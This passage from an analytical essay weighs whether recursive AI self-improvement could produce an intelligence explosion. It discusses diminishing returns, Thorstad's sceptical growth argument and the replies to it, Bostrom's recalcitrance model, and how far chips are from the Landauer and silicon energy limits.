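Specialized chips provided another way past the barrier. Google's third-generation TPU, a chip built for machine learning, performed two to four times as many operations per second as Nvidia's V100 GPU, according to Asterisk, even though its transistors were made with an older manufacturing process. The article puts the possible gain from specialization at up to ten times. That gain runs out once designers have removed everything a task doesn't need.

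Engineers overcame the barrier that the wavelength of light posed to chipmaking. For years they printed circuits with ultraviolet light of 193 nanometres, using techniques such as printing one layer in several passes to make details far smaller than the wavelength. Extreme-ultraviolet lithography uses light of 13.5 nanometres. Researchers made the first images with it in the mid-1980s, but chips printed this way reached volume production only around 2019. Air and glass absorb the light, so the machines work in a vacuum and use mirrors. They produce the light by firing a laser at tiny droplets of molten tin. Only ASML makes these machines, which cost well over $100 million each.

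This fits Moravec's account, since the successor existed long before the industry needed it. It also took more than thirty years to get from the laboratory to the factory. In 1998 Moravec was answering people who thought a billion dollars was too much to spend on a chip plant, and a leading plant now costs around twenty times that.

Prices are the part of the record that least supports Kurzweil, who measured progress in calculations per dollar. Transistors kept getting smaller, but Asterisk cites estimates by the consultancy International Business Strategies that the cost of each one stopped falling in 2011 and later rose to levels last seen around 2005. Better design can still improve computing per dollar, but one of the main things making the fifth of his technologies cheaper had stopped doing so before the sixth was ready. Three-dimensional chips have so far been mostly stacked memory,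 where heat limits how many layers manufacturers can use.

Getting past one barrier can also expose another. By the same article's figures, processors became 90,000 times faster at arithmetic over about twenty years, while the rate at which main memory could supply them with data rose only thirtyfold. The article calculated that if this rate were the limiting factor, the computing power usable in a training run could grow by no more than 17 times by 2040, which it compared to waiting until 2040 for GPT-5. OpenAI released a model with that name in August 2025. The date alone can't refute the calculation, because the name doesn't show how much computation the model used, but the article had already listed some ways around the limit, including stacked memory and algorithms that fetch data less often. The barrier was real, and it was overcome by several improvements at once, which is fairly typical.

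### How far the record can be extended

In their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig point out that other technologies have followed S-curves, and that a new technology doesn't always take over when an old one levels off. Airliners cruise at about 900 kilometres per hour, as they did in the early 1960s. Concorde flew more than twice as fast, but airlines retired it in 2003 without a successor. Faster flight was physically possible, but too few passengers would pay for it.

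The physicist Theodore Modis, a long-standing critic of Kurzweil, argues that growth in nature follows S-curves and that an exponential is only the early part of one. If so, Kurzweil's whole chain of technologies may be the lower half of a larger S-curve. Kurzweil's data can't rule this out, just as three years of growth in the earlier table couldn't reveal a distant ceiling.

In a 1999 mailing-list exchange about Moravec's equations, Billy Brown argued that making computers faster is more like making factories more efficient than like making aeroplanes faster, because there are so many ways to do it. His comparison has since held for total computing power, to which cores, special-purpose designs and stacked memory have all contributed, but not for clock speed, which has levelled off as aeroplane speeds did.

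Even without these doubts, the record of successions is short. Kurzweil counts at least four occasions on which a new computing technology took over from an old one. Laplace's rule of succession is a standard way to estimate the chance of further successes when nothing else is known about the process. After n successes and no failures, the chance that the next m attempts all succeed is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). With n = 4, the chance of one more succession is 5/6, of five more in a row 1/2, and of ten more 1/3. As m grows without limit, the chance falls to zero. The rule is crude, and it overstates computing's chances because people chose to study computing for its past success. Still, the record makes one or two more successions fairly likely, which may be enough for the far-enough reading of the argument, while the every-barrier reading needs all of them.

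Future barriers may also differ from past ones. Almost everything on Moravec's list from the 1970s was a limit on a method, which engineers could escape by changing the light, the insulation or the way they implanted impurities. The leakage that ended Dennard scaling is closer to a physical limit. At room temperature, an ordinary transistor, however well made, needs a change of at least about 60 millivolts to cut its current tenfold, because heat gives some electrons enough energy to get across. Engineers can cool the chip or invent a switch that works on a different principle, but refining the ordinary transistor won't get them below that figure. Landauer's limit is stricter, because it applies to any device that erases a bit. As technology improves, more of the remaining barriers will be of this kind, and the successes of the 1970s are a poor guide to them.

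## The view that returns shrink before an explosion can happen

An intelligence explosion could also fail without hitting any particular barrier. Each generation of AI might find smaller improvements than the last, so that progress fades out well below physical limits. Chalmers calls diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to his argument, and the sceptics' best case depends on them.

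### Gains that shrink

In Chalmers's example of gains of 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, a system that starts at 100 goes to 110, 115.5, 118.4 and 119.9, and never gets past about 121.4. Almost all the progress comes in the first few generations.

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh (2016) gives a similar case in which each change is half the size of the last and the system never more than doubles its intelligence. This limit holds if the first change is half of the starting level, since 1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 2. Walsh still expected AI to overtake people within 30 or 40 years, and doubted only that runaway growth would follow.

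Halving is a harsh assumption, though, and milder ones give very different results. These invented cases all start at human level with a gain of 10%:

| Gains in successive generations | Highest level, as a multiple of human level | Generations needed to reach 100 times human level |
|---|---|---|
| 10% every time | no ceiling | 49 |
| Each gain 2% smaller than the last (10%, 9.8%, 9.6%, …) | about 130 | 144 |
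| Each gain 3% smaller than the last (10%, 9.7%, 9.4%, …) | about 26 | never |
| Each gain half the last (10%, 5%, 2.5%, …) | about 1.2 | never |
| 1/10, 1/11, 1/12, … (10%, 9.1%, 8.3%, …) | no ceiling | 990 |

In *The Singularity May Be Near*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2017) replied to Walsh that many diminishing series still grow without bound. His example is the harmonic series, 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + …, which eventually passes any number. This is true but not much help, because it takes about 1.5 × 10⁴³ terms for the sum to pass 100. The last row of the table shows percentage gains that shrink in the same pattern. These gains compound, but a hundredfold rise still takes 990 generations. If each gain is instead 2% smaller than the one before, total growth has a ceiling, yet a hundredfold rise takes only 144 generations.

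The test for the far-enough reading is therefore how fast the gains shrink, not whether the series converges. In the table, a change from 2% to 3% reverses the answer. Ord warns that feedback loops near the borderline are extremely sensitive to such small differences, while measurements of intelligence are rough and noisy.

Ord also shows that shrinking gains can take ability past every finite level by a fixed date, provided that the gains add up without limit and generations shorten quickly enough. For example, gains of 1, ½, ⅓ and so on would be enough if the nth generation took 1/n^1.01 years, although the date would be about a century away. But generation times would have to get arbitrarily close to zero, which he considers highly unlikely.

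Yampolskiy adds that an improving system may make increasingly valuable discoveries, and concludes that it is "just as possible" that returns won't diminish. He gives no evidence that the two outcomes are equally likely. In an earlier paper, he expected returns to diminish quickly once researchers had made the easiest gains.

Chalmers again appeals to speed, which he expects to produce at least some of the effects of an explosion even if gains in intelligence shrink. Walsh objects to this kind of reasoning with an example adapted from the writer Vernor Vinge, in which a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. The example counts against the idea that speed creates new abilities, but it is a weaker objection to Chalmers, because his machines can already do research and a researcher who thinks faster gets more done.

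### Problems that get harder

Gains might also shrink because the work gets harder, even if the designers keep improving. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and Mark Greaves called this the "complexity brake" in a 2011 article that Walsh quotes. As scientists study a natural system more deeply, they need more specialized knowledge and more complicated theories. Allen and Greaves expected this to slow progress towards understanding cognition. Walsh concludes more generally that even exponential improvement in AI may not be enough if the difficulty of the problems rises faster.

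The brake slows AI only to the extent that building AI depends on understanding cognition. Walsh's own account of deep learning, the method behind current systems, suggests that building AI may not require much of this understanding. He attributes the advances of the time in speech recognition and other fields largely to bigger data sets and deeper neural networks, which researchers could build without a theory of how people think.

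Walsh puts more weight on the difference between doing a task well and getting better at improving oneself. He pointed out that systems that had learned to recognize speech had done nothing to improve deep learning, and that people had made every advance in its algorithms. This is no longer entirely true, since Ord lists cases in which AI has found better optimization algorithms for training neural networks, designed a more efficient way to multiply matrices and helped write the code for new AI systems. He describes these as minor examples of partial automation, so Walsh's distinction still partly holds.

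### Thorstad's growth argument

Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis*, published in 2024, is the most detailed version of the sceptical case. He grants that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may get close to the human level. He disputes the assumption that their intelligence will then grow at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

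The strength of that assumption depends on the kind of growth. At 2% a year, a thousandfold rise takes almost 350 years. If growth doubles the level every two years, the same rise takes 20 years, which Thorstad still regards as too slow for what people usually mean by an intelligence explosion. Many authors therefore use hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity at a definite date. In a model in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times greater within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

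Thorstad compares this with world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A 1960 model, a hyperbola fitted to population growth, predicted an infinite population by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and the projections he cites have population levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100.

This is a good warning against extending a curve, but it defines an explosion more strictly than Chalmers does. In his amplification premise, "soon after" means within decades. Exponential growth that produced a thousandfold rise over twenty years would satisfy that premise, so an argument against hyperbolic growth leaves much of his claim unrefuted.

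Thorstad gives five reasons for doubt. The first is that sustained growth at these rates is so implausible that its defenders need extraordinary evidence. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites a survey in which AI researchers gave a median probability of 20% to explosive growth two years after machines reach a high level of intelligence. The survey can't establish that such growth will happen, but a claim that the median respondent gives a 20% chance isn't as implausible as Thorstad's argument requires.

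His next reason is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the remaining fish are the deepest and wariest. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s, they approved fewer than one. Rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. He argues that AI researchers would face the same problem, because the difficulty comes from the ideas that remain, not from who is looking for them.

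Defenders mostly accept that ideas get harder to find, as Thorstad acknowledges, and many put this into their models. They answer that each discovery would make more research possible. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) contains a model in which ideas always get harder to find, but an explosion in software still happens if a measure of the returns to research, r*, is greater than 1. Each 1% added to cumulative research, after a discount for duplicated work, changes the growth rate by r* − 1 percent. If r* is 1.2, doubling cumulative research raises the growth rate by about 15%. If r* is 0.8, it lowers the growth rate by about 13%, and the explosion never starts. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, so we can't tell from that alone whether an explosion would happen without measuring r*.

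Bottlenecks are the third reason. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process but not the rest, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. Thorstad finds it implausible that mining materials, building factories and generating power could all become thousands of times more efficient overnight. This is a strong objection to an explosion within days but a weaker one to an explosion over decades, since running AI research ten times faster would already be a dramatic change.

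Thorstad's fourth reason is physical constraints. Chips need more energy, factories need more capital, and transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. He allows that engineers may find ways around these constraints, and argues only that growth will slow while they look, and perhaps afterwards as well. This can be true even if no fundamental limit is close. His fifth reason is that intelligence grows more slowly than the hardware it runs on, and his reply to Bostrom depends on this.

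### Recalcitrance

Bostrom's model divides one quantity by another:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. Suppose that optimization power is proportional to the system's intelligence, I, because the system does the design work. If recalcitrance is constant, then dI/dt = kI, which is exponential growth. If recalcitrance falls as 1/I, then dI/dt = kI², which is hyperbolic growth.

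Bostrom supports the second assumption with Moore's law. If roughly constant effort doubles a system's capacity every eighteen months, each doubling adds twice as many units of capacity as the one before, so the effort per unit halves.

Thorstad finds two mistakes in this reasoning. First, the effort was not constant. He cites an estimate by Bloom and colleagues that by 2014 doubling chip capacity took eighteen times as much research as in 1971. Second, chip capacity is not the same as intelligence. He concludes that the recalcitrance of hardware has been rising, and that the recalcitrance of intelligence has been rising strongly.

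The eighteenfold figure doesn't show this by itself, because it measures effort per doubling and Bostrom's recalcitrance is effort per unit. At one doubling every two years, chip capacity rose about three millionfold between 1971 and 2014. In 2014, eighteen times as much effort was adding about three million times as many units per year as in 1971, so the effort per unit had fallen by a factor of more than 160,000. If intelligence were proportional to capacity, recalcitrance would have fallen nearly as fast as Bostrom assumed, and his model would still give hyperbolic growth.

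If each doubling of capacity adds only a fixed amount of intelligence, however, eighteen times the effort per doubling means eighteen times the recalcitrance, and Thorstad's conclusion follows. His argument therefore depends almost entirely on his second objection, that hardware isn't intelligence.

Bostrom gives other reasons to expect low recalcitrance. Programmers might simplify the first brain emulation or go on to emulate other people's brains, and an AI might learn from the whole Library of Congress. Thorstad thinks such improvements are plausible but sees no reason why they should continue for long enough. He notes that humanity already has the Library of Congress, and it has helped people only to a limited extent. Bostrom also suggests that a single clever insight about software might produce superintelligence, but Thorstad thinks this restates the original hope.

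He treats Chalmers's evidence in much the same way. Chalmers argues that small differences in design ability can make large differences to what people design. His example is Alan Turing, who designed a computer when an average person would have designed nothing important. From this he infers that a 10% gain in intelligence would probably produce a gain of much more than 10% in the next generation.

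Thorstad objects that this is one observation from the beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and still unable to design a computer, so the example concerns design ability rather than intelligence. It isn't obvious that the gap in design ability was small, or that Turing's machines had any design ability. The last point is the most damaging, because the proportionality thesis requires designers who produce better designers, and Turing's computers didn't design anything.

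But the complaint about using one stretch of history applies to Thorstad's examples of drugs, crops and chips as much as to Turing. Ord shows that, without strong assumptions about the shape of the whole curve, returns over a finite range can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion. He says they are still evidence, but of a limited kind.

### What more computing has bought

Thorstad bases the claim that intelligence lags behind hardware on *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, by Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022). They collected records of how well computers performed at five tasks and how much computing power each system used. For each task, they fitted a straight line relating performance to the logarithm of computing power. The slope gives the improvement associated with a tenfold increase in computing power.

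| Task | Change with ten times the computing power | Share of variation in performance that computing explains |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 more Elo points | 88% |
| Go | 246 more Elo points | 49% |
| Weather | error in three-day temperature forecasts falls by a third of a degree Fahrenheit | 73–94%, depending on how far ahead the forecast looks |
| Protein folding | 6.7 more points on a 100-point scale | 87% |
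| Oil exploration | BP's drilling success rises by 43 percentage points | 85% |

In each case, computing power grew exponentially while the gains were roughly linear. For example, the American weather agency's computing power grew nearly a trillionfold between 1956 and 2017. Its average error for three-day forecasts fell from 5.8 degrees in 1972 to 3.0 in 2017.

In chess, returns shrink because each extra move of foresight multiplies the number of positions to examine. If each player has ten possible moves per turn, looking four moves ahead means examining 10,000 positions. Looking six ahead means examining a million, which takes a hundred times as much computation. Doubling the resolution of a weather model in all three dimensions takes eight times as much.

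Some of these results are much firmer than others. Thompson and colleagues went through about 200 papers on protein folding and found usable figures on computing in only five. The oil result comes from BP alone, because the researchers had too few data points for the other companies or didn't trust their data. They also first subtracted a trend for wells becoming harder to find. Programs also improved over the same years as the hardware. The study cites an estimate that a modern chess program running on an ordinary computer from 1994 would have matched the world champion Garry Kasparov, years before IBM's Deep Blue did so with far more computing power. The slopes therefore don't measure how much could be gained by improving software on fixed hardware.

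Thorstad also uses transistor counts to argue that intelligence lags behind hardware. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years. He thinks many readers will find that implausible, and asks anyone who accepts it to explain what they mean by "intelligence" and why increasing it should proportionally increase the ability to design AI.

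This comparison works against anyone who equates hardware with intelligence, but Chalmers doesn't. His thesis relates a designer's intelligence to that of its successor, and a chip with more transistors isn't necessarily a better designer. The comparison applies mainly to the two loops that involve chips, where better hardware has to produce better designers before the next round.

### Linear on which scale?

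Elo ratings, as Ord points out, are logarithms of playing strength, so a linear rise in Elo is an exponential rise in strength. A lead of 400 Elo points means odds of ten to one. Chess programs gain 242 points from ten times the computing, which multiplies their odds against a fixed opponent by about four. Over the hundred-millionfold rise in computing that the study recorded for chess, strength measured by these odds would have grown about 70,000-fold. Strength therefore grew exponentially with time, as computing did, but at a slower rate.

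Part of Thorstad's argument still holds after the change of scale, since a fourfold gain from ten times the computing is less than proportionate. But he also says that if intelligence grows less than proportionately with computing, exponential growth in intelligence would require faster-than-exponential growth in computing. That is true if intelligence grows as the logarithm of computing, but not if it grows as computing raised to a fixed power, as playing strength does here.

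The other three tasks have a different problem because their measures have fixed limits. Drilling success can't exceed 100%, a protein score can't exceed 100, and a forecasting error can't fall below zero. Such measures can't grow exponentially for long, however capable the system becomes.

Ord finds that replacing a measure with its logarithm doesn't change whether growth reaches infinity by a fixed date, though it can make exponential growth look linear. The choice between Elo and playing strength therefore doesn't affect Thorstad's case against hyperbolic growth, but it matters a great deal to his claim that gains have been linear at best.

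He invites his opponents to name a measure that shows consistent exponential growth, and says nobody has yet supplied a plausible one. The "time horizon" used by METR, an organization that tests AI systems, is now at least a candidate. It estimates how long a task can be, in the time a person would need for it, before a system becomes unreliable. Ord describes its recent growth as exponential or perhaps faster.

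He also cautions that an infinite time horizon would mean only perfect reliability on the kinds of computer work tested. A system could achieve that and still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning. Since developers were using far more computing power over the same years, the trend doesn't show that ability keeps pace with resources. But it is evidence against the claim that exponential inputs have brought at best linear gains on almost any measure.

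None of these scales measures the ability that the explosion argument is about, which is the ability to build a better AI system.

### Replies since 2024

In *Rebooting the Singularity*, Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025) defend the hypothesis against Thorstad and other recent critics by separating a weak version from a strong one. They argue that the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety, has better arguments for it and is less open to the objections. They also defend the strong version, using data on machine learning and a new growth model. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* more cautiously concludes that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but that self-improvement could credibly change AI capabilities within a short time in ways that matter for safety.

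Both replies abandon, or at least stop relying on, some of the claims that Thorstad attacks. His arguments about sustained hyperbolic growth are much weaker against a short burst of rapid progress.

In an online discussion of their paper, a commenter again raised the problem of sublinear returns, asking why twice the computing should count as twice as many researchers when giving a chatbot twice as long to think doesn't make its answers twice as good. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson replied that copies of an AI researcher would work on many tasks in parallel, not on one task for longer. They added that copying a talented engineer might even be better than hiring, because a company that keeps hiring has to accept weaker candidates.

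The commenter agreed about the first few copies. But a large company staffed only by Avas would have all of Ava's blind spots and nobody to argue with her. Growth models use an exponent, λ, to account for researchers duplicating one another's work. If thousands of identical researchers tend to have the same ideas, λ could be low enough to prevent an explosion even if good ideas were not becoming much harder to find.

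## How far today's chips are from physical limits

No number of AI researchers, however varied their ideas, can design a chip that exceeds physical limits. Chips could become roughly three million times more energy-efficient before reaching the nearest fundamental limit, though this estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more. Silicon transistors will probably stop improving much earlier, after about a 200-fold gain.

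### The least heat a computer can give off

The nearest fundamental limit is Landauer's limit, the minimum heat given off by erasing one bit. It equals kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature above absolute zero. Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* explains that the laws of motion never turn two different states of the world into one, so when a bit is erased from a computer's memory, its information must go somewhere else. If it goes into the random motion of molecules, it becomes heat.

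At 300 K, or 27°C, the minimum is:

1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 = 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit

One joule, the energy a one-watt lamp uses in a second, therefore pays for at most about 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures.

Cooling the computer lowers the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, but on Earth it doesn't lower the total once refrigeration is included. At 3 K, the minimum is a hundredth of what it is at 300 K. Even a perfect refrigerator, however, needs 99 joules of work to move one joule of heat from 3 K to a room at 300 K, so the total is the same as without cooling.

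Landauer's limit applies only to operations that lose information. NOT turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so the output reveals the input. AND gives 0 for three different pairs of inputs, so an output of 0 doesn't reveal which pair it was. Ordinary chips lose information all the time, but Lloyd credits Charles Bennett with showing in 1973 that any computation can run on reversible operations alone. Such a computer could in principle use less energy than Landauer's limit suggests.

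Today's chips also use far more energy than Landauer's limit requires. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) puts the heat from each switch of a modern logic gate at between a thousand and a million times that limit. Part of the excess comes from running gates fast, because Landauer's figure describes an ideal, very slow erasure. According to *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* (2026), a strongly pessimistic preprint, the best practical gates typically give off about 100,000 times the minimum.

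### Light and quantum mechanics

The speed of light limits how large a computer can be if its parts must work in step. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, calculate that light travels only 16 centimetres during one clock cycle of the H100, an AI chip NVIDIA announced in 2022. Light would need hundreds of cycles to cross a large data centre, so distant chips have to do most of their work without waiting for one another.

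The speed of light limits the speed explosion, but not how much computing a joule can power. After twenty doublings of clock speed, each cycle would be about a million times shorter, and light would travel about 160 nanometres per cycle, not much more than the distance between neighbouring transistors on an H100.

The Margolus–Levitin theorem, a result in quantum mechanics, sets another limit on speed. It implies that a system with average energy E needs at least πħ/2E seconds to move from one distinguishable state to another, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. The system can therefore perform at most 2E/πħ operations per second, or about 6 × 10³³ per joule of energy. The physicist Hans Bremermann had earlier proposed a limit of about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second for a kilogram of matter. Lloyd notes that critics said limits of this kind rested on a misreading of the uncertainty relation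 between energy and time.

Lloyd's limit for a kilogram of matter, which Kurzweil's curve would exceed, is four times Bremermann's. He derived it by applying the newer theorem to a one-litre "ultimate laptop" that uses all its mass-energy (E = mc²) for computing. To use its full memory as well, the laptop would have to turn all its matter into energy, and it would resemble a plasma at about a billion degrees. Even if only one operation in ten billion produced an error, removing the errors would take about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, roughly the power output of the Sun.

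A one-kilogram computer that stored one bit on each atomic nucleus and left the matter intact might perform 10⁴⁰ operations per second. If each operation erased one bit at room temperature, Landauer's limit implies that the computer would give off at least 3 × 10¹⁹ watts, well over a hundred times all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Any chip that resembles today's would overheat long before it came near the quantum limits, so those limits won't constrain the next few generations.

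### Working out the six orders of magnitude

Forethought estimated in March 2025 how far chips are from Landauer's limit. The calculation has four steps:

1. At room temperature, one joule allows at most 3 × 10²⁰ erasures.
2. An operation on 8-bit numbers takes in two of them and puts out one, so it loses at least 8 bits. Forethought rounds this up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps.
3. Dividing 3 × 10²⁰ by 10 gives 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule.
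4. Chips achieve about 10¹³ operations per joule, which leaves a factor of three million, or about 6.5 OOMs.

Because the calculation only multiplies and divides, a tenfold error in any input moves the answer by one OOM:

| Assumption | Room left (OOMs) |
|---|---|
| Forethought's inputs | 6.5 |
| 100 erasures per operation | 5.5 |
| 1 erasure per operation | 7.5 |
| Chips already at 10¹⁴ operations per joule | 5.5 |
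| Chips only at 10¹² operations per joule | 7.5 |
| 100 erasures per operation and chips at 10¹⁴ | 4.5 |

Temperature hardly matters, since a chip at 100°C loses only a tenth of an OOM compared with one at 27°C.

Forethought's starting figure is fairly close to the rated efficiency of 2026 hardware. NVIDIA lists its Rubin GPU at 17.5 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second, and *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026) gives the chip's power as 1,800 to 2,300 watts, depending on the setting. That is 7.6 × 10¹² to 9.7 × 10¹² operations per joule, just below Forethought's figure. NVIDIA's specifications for a complete 100-megawatt site imply 7 × 10¹², but only if every chip runs at its peak rate. *Photons = Tokens* reports that GPU clusters achieve only 45–55% of their theoretical peak.

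The assumption of ten erasures is much less reliable. Ten is close to the minimum for any machine, but an ordinary multiplier erases far more. For 8-bit numbers, it would use 64 AND gates and a network of adders, and it erases their intermediate results. To reach ten, a chip would have to undo those steps instead of erasing their results, which is already a form of reversible computing.

Ho and colleagues estimate that a 4-bit operation requires between 30 and 3,000 transistor switches. Multiplying 8-bit numbers takes about four times as much circuitry, so the range for 8-bit numbers is 120 to 12,000. If each switch erased one bit at Landauer's limit, between 3.4 and 5.4 OOMs would be left. A more pessimistic back-of-the-envelope calculation in *The next AI winter will be due to energy costs*, an online discussion, assumes about a million erasures per operation and puts a games console perhaps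 three OOMs from the physical limits. With a million erasures, Forethought's method would leave only 1.5 OOMs. But the million-erasure figure describes the circuits in a console rather than the best possible ones, and consoles mostly work with 32-bit numbers, which take about sixteen times as much circuitry to multiply as 8-bit ones.

So 6.5 OOMs is better read as an upper estimate for chips that use ordinary logic. Three to five OOMs seems more defensible, unless designers learn to avoid most bit erasures.

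### How much further silicon can go

Landauer's limit does not account for how transistors work. *The World Model Planning Accelerator (WMPA)* (2026), a hardware design for robots, therefore treats the energy needed to charge and discharge a gate as the more realistic minimum. Ho and colleagues made the most detailed estimate of this kind of limit. They studied CMOS, the silicon technology in almost all processors, and divided its energy use into switching, wires and leakage.

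Landauer's limit alone would allow a transistor to use as little as about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per switch, but a transistor that stored so little energy would flip at random too often. Ho and colleagues instead assume 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules per switch.

Every signal also has to charge a wire, which costs:

energy = capacitance per metre × length of wire × number of wires × voltage²

Shorter wires and lower voltages save energy, but the capacitance per metre of wire has barely changed in more than a decade. Chips now run at about 0.7 volts. They could in theory run at 0.036 volts, but "on" and "off" would then differ so little that correcting the errors would probably use up the energy saved. The estimate therefore assumes between 0.1 and 0.6 volts.

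Leakage does not matter much. With the leakage currents of older transistors, an 80-billion-transistor chip would waste about 520 watts when idle. FinFETs, which are transistors with a raised, fin-shaped channel, could cut this to about 0.01 watts.

The middle of each range gives about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules for switching and about the same for wires. Ho and colleagues drew random values from all the ranges and found a typical limit of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. They assume that energy rises with the square of the number of bits, which gives 2.9 × 10¹⁴ for 16-bit operations. The H100 performs about 1.4 × 10¹² per joule, which leaves room for about a 207-fold improvement. Their summary for the research organization Epoch AI gives a range of 50 to 1,000 times. Ho and colleagues estimate a 50% chance that progress stops before about a 200-fold improvement. Epoch's website still carried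 these figures in May 2026.

The calculation is probably generous to silicon in counting only the short wires inside the arithmetic unit and ignoring the longer wires to memory. It also excludes reversible logic, optical connections, analogue circuits, carbon nanotubes and chips that compute inside their memory, so it doesn't set a limit on what a different technology could do.

On the same assumptions, Rubin is still 120 to 310 times below the silicon limit, depending on the precision of the numbers and the power setting. Nearly all its progress has come at low precision. Chu and colleagues find that it performs about 3.5 times as many 4-bit and 8-bit operations per second as its predecessor, but only 1.6 times as many 16-bit ones. At 16 bits, it performs 1.7 to 2.2 × 10¹² operations per joule. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) had already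 reported 2.1 × 10¹² for a Meta chip. Using fewer bits brings real gains, but the reductions can't continue for long because each number needs at least one bit.

### Between two orders of magnitude and six

The assumption about successive generations matters most between the silicon limit and Landauer's limit. Reaching the silicon limit would take a 200-fold gain, which is between seven and eight doublings, or about 16 years at the historical rate of 40% a year. AI designers might get there much sooner, and until then each generation could be a refinement of the last, though perhaps an increasingly difficult one. Forethought's 6.5 orders of magnitude would require another fourteen doublings, which refining silicon can't supply.

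Suppose, for illustration, that an AI system starts at human level and that its ability grows with computing power as playing strength does in chess, about fourfold for every tenfold increase. Silicon's 200-fold gain would multiply the system's ability by about 24, which would fall short of superintelligence if that means 100 times human ability. Chips near Landauer's limit, with a three-millionfold gain, would multiply it by about 8,000, far more than enough.

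In that example, a system 24 times as capable as a person would have to find and develop a replacement for silicon. Landauer's limit doesn't rule out a replacement, but that doesn't mean the system could build one.

Even a large gain in energy efficiency might lower the cost of computing only slightly, because chips cost much more than the electricity to run them. Ho and colleagues estimate that an H100 cost $30,000 in 2023 and that the electricity to run it for five years costs about $3,000. If the price of the chip stayed the same, a 200-fold gain in efficiency would cut the combined cost by only about 9%. Efficiency matters more when a company can buy plenty of chips but can't get enough power for them.

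### What might replace silicon transistors

Reversible computing is the only candidate that could get below Landauer's limit. A conventional chip charges a wire and then discharges it, losing nearly all the energy as heat. A reversible circuit charges the wire gradually and recovers most of the energy afterwards. The energy lost is roughly inversely proportional to the switching time, so switching ten times more slowly wastes about a tenth as much. But the chip's owner would then need ten times as many circuits to do the same work in the same time, which would cost far more than it saved while chips cost ten times as much as their electricity. Researchers have built working circuits, and the start-up Vaire Computing was developing prototype chips in 2025, but major AI chips still use conventional logic.

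Light is closer to practical use, though mainly for carrying data. An optical connection uses almost the same energy over a hundred metres as over one, whereas an electrical connection uses more the longer it is. NVIDIA's Spectrum-6 network switch comes in a version with the optical parts inside the chip's package, but Chu and colleagues expect the version with separate, pluggable parts to be more common. Computing with light is much less advanced. Asterisk describes experimental optical switches that are a thousand times faster than transistors, but the channels that guide the light have to be hundreds of nanometres wide, so designers can't pack them densely.

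Each Rubin GPU has eight stacks of memory chips, and three-dimensional stacking has begun to spread beyond memory. Manufacturers sell processors with a layer of memory on top of the logic, and they have stacked transistors directly on one another in the laboratory. Stacking shortens wires and fits more transistors into the same area. It does not reduce the energy used each time a transistor switches, so ten layers, each as active as a single-layer chip, would give off about ten times as much heat through the same surface.

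Superconducting circuits carry current without resistance and can switch with very little energy. Most designs have to run at about 4 K, where an ideal refrigerator uses 74 joules to remove one joule of heat and real ones use several hundred. The circuits must therefore use several hundred times less energy than silicon to match its total energy use. They are also bulky, and the largest superconducting chips contain roughly a million switches, compared with Rubin's 336 billion transistors. IBM spent more than a decade trying to build a superconducting computer before giving up in 1983.

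Analogue chips represent numbers with physical quantities such as currents. Applying a voltage across a device with an adjustable conductance produces a current equal to the voltage times the conductance, and joining several wires adds their currents. A grid of such devices can do much of a neural network's computation without fetching the network's weights from memory. Noise limits the precision, and converting between analogue and digital signals uses up part of the energy saved. Companies have sold small analogue chips for specialized tasks, but leading developers still train their models on digital ones.

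The gains from these technologies don't simply multiply, since optical links don't make arithmetic more efficient and stacking makes heat harder to remove. Only reversible and superconducting logic directly reduce the energy used in switching, and both are among the least mature of these technologies. Moravec's account of the 1970s offers some encouragement, because a successor can spend years in the laboratory before industry needs it. But technologies that never succeed can also spend years there, and superconducting computers have been in development since before the engineers he describes wrote their articles.

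### Memory, data movement and cooling

Arithmetic often accounts for only a small share of the energy a computation uses. According to Ho and colleagues, a 16-bit operation uses about 0.15 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while reading one bit from main memory uses about 5. Fetching a 16-bit number therefore takes around 500 times as much energy as performing one operation on it. If a program used each number only once, even perfectly efficient arithmetic circuits would save almost no energy.

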